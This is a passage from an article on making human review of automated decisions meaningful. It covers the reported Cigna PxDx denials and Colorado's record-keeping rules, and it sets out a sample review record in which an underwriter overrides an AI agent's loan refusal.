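The average allows for a few careful reviews, but not many. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each of just 3,000 claims, 1% of the total, they would have had no time left in the 100 hours for the other 297,000. The record shows that almost none of the denials can have followed a doctor's reading of the patient's file, though it can't show whether any particular denial was wrong.

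Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, and that it matches codes using simple technology rather than AI. It also said that the checks happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care.

If the system only matches codes, a doctor may have little to judge, and the doctor's signature then gives patients the false impression that someone with medical knowledge considered their case. A patient who has already had the test may still have to pay for it. Appeals would have corrected few of the mistakes, since the company estimated in one document that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

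Any organisation that records when reviewers open and close files can use those times to show when reviewers could not have read the files in full. At about 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes 12 minutes to read. A reviewer whose median time on such files is 40 seconds can't be reading them in full, even if the policy requires it. Some cases can be decided from a single page, so a short review isn't always a bad one, but an organisation with thousands of short reviews should find out what its reviewers are skipping.

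### A model review record

Colorado's law requires organisations to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to show compliance. The August draft of the rules lists what a record of an appeal review should contain, including the reviewer's identity and training, the times, the evidence available, the outcome and a written justification. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers considered. A reviewer can have 12 documents available and open only one, so a list of the available evidence doesn't show what the reviewer considered.

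The following record covers both. It describes an imaginary review of a loan refusal before it takes effect:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **What the agent proposed** | 9:02. Agent version 4.1 proposes refusing a $12,000 loan because the applicant's income is too irregular |
| **Reviewer** | A named underwriter, trained in sole traders' accounts, who can approve loans of up to $25,000 and caught 16 of 20 seeded errors in the last test |
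| **What the reviewer saw, and when** | 9:40: application and 12 months of bank statements. 9:47: the agent's proposal and reasons. Not opened: last year's tax return |
| **First view** | 9:46, before seeing the proposal: approve, because the income is seasonal |
| **Other evidence used** | 9:49: call to the applicant's main client, who confirmed a contract until December |
| **Time spent** | 18 minutes, including a six-minute call |
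| **Outcome** | 9:58: override, loan approved |
| **Reason** | The agent judged the income from three winter months. Over the full year, it covers the repayments comfortably |
| **Follow-up** | Refusal letter cancelled at 9:59. Repayments to be checked after 12 months |

Software can fill in most of the record. The underwriter has to write only the first view, a note of the call, and the reason, which might take two minutes. The agent shouldn't draft the reason, because the underwriter could then approve an explanation as carelessly as a decision. For batch review, the organisation should add how it selected the file and how long the decision had been in force. For an appeal, it should add what the applicant disputed and whether the reviewer had any part in the original decision.

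The organisation also needs to log, in less detail, the decisions that nobody reviewed. Otherwise, someone reading a thousand excellent review records could fail to realise that they cover only one decision in 50.

Even a complete record can't prove that the reviewer paid attention. A reviewer who had a file open for 18 minutes may have read it carefully or may have been talking to a colleague. If managers begin to reward long reviews, reviewers will leave files open for longer. A record is therefore more useful for showing that a real review didn't happen than that it did. For example, a reviewer who had a file open for 1.2 seconds can't have read the year of bank statements in it.

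The record also cannot prove why the reviewer decided as they did. People can write a sound reason for a choice they made on other grounds, and may not know that the agent's proposal influenced them. The first view in the example is useful because it shows what the underwriter thought before seeing the agent's answer. It would be much less useful if the underwriter already knew that the queue contained only proposed refusals.

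Finally, the record can't prove that the decision was right. The client may have exaggerated the contract, or the applicant may fall ill and default on a loan that was reasonable when the underwriter approved it. To learn how often its reviewers are right, the organisation has to plant known errors and have other people decide some of the same cases blind.

Detailed records also put reviewers under surveillance. A manager could use a log of every page opened and every pause to blame an underwriter for a mistake that an impossible caseload made likely. The organisation should therefore record the day's caseload and time target with each review, along with the name of the manager who set them.
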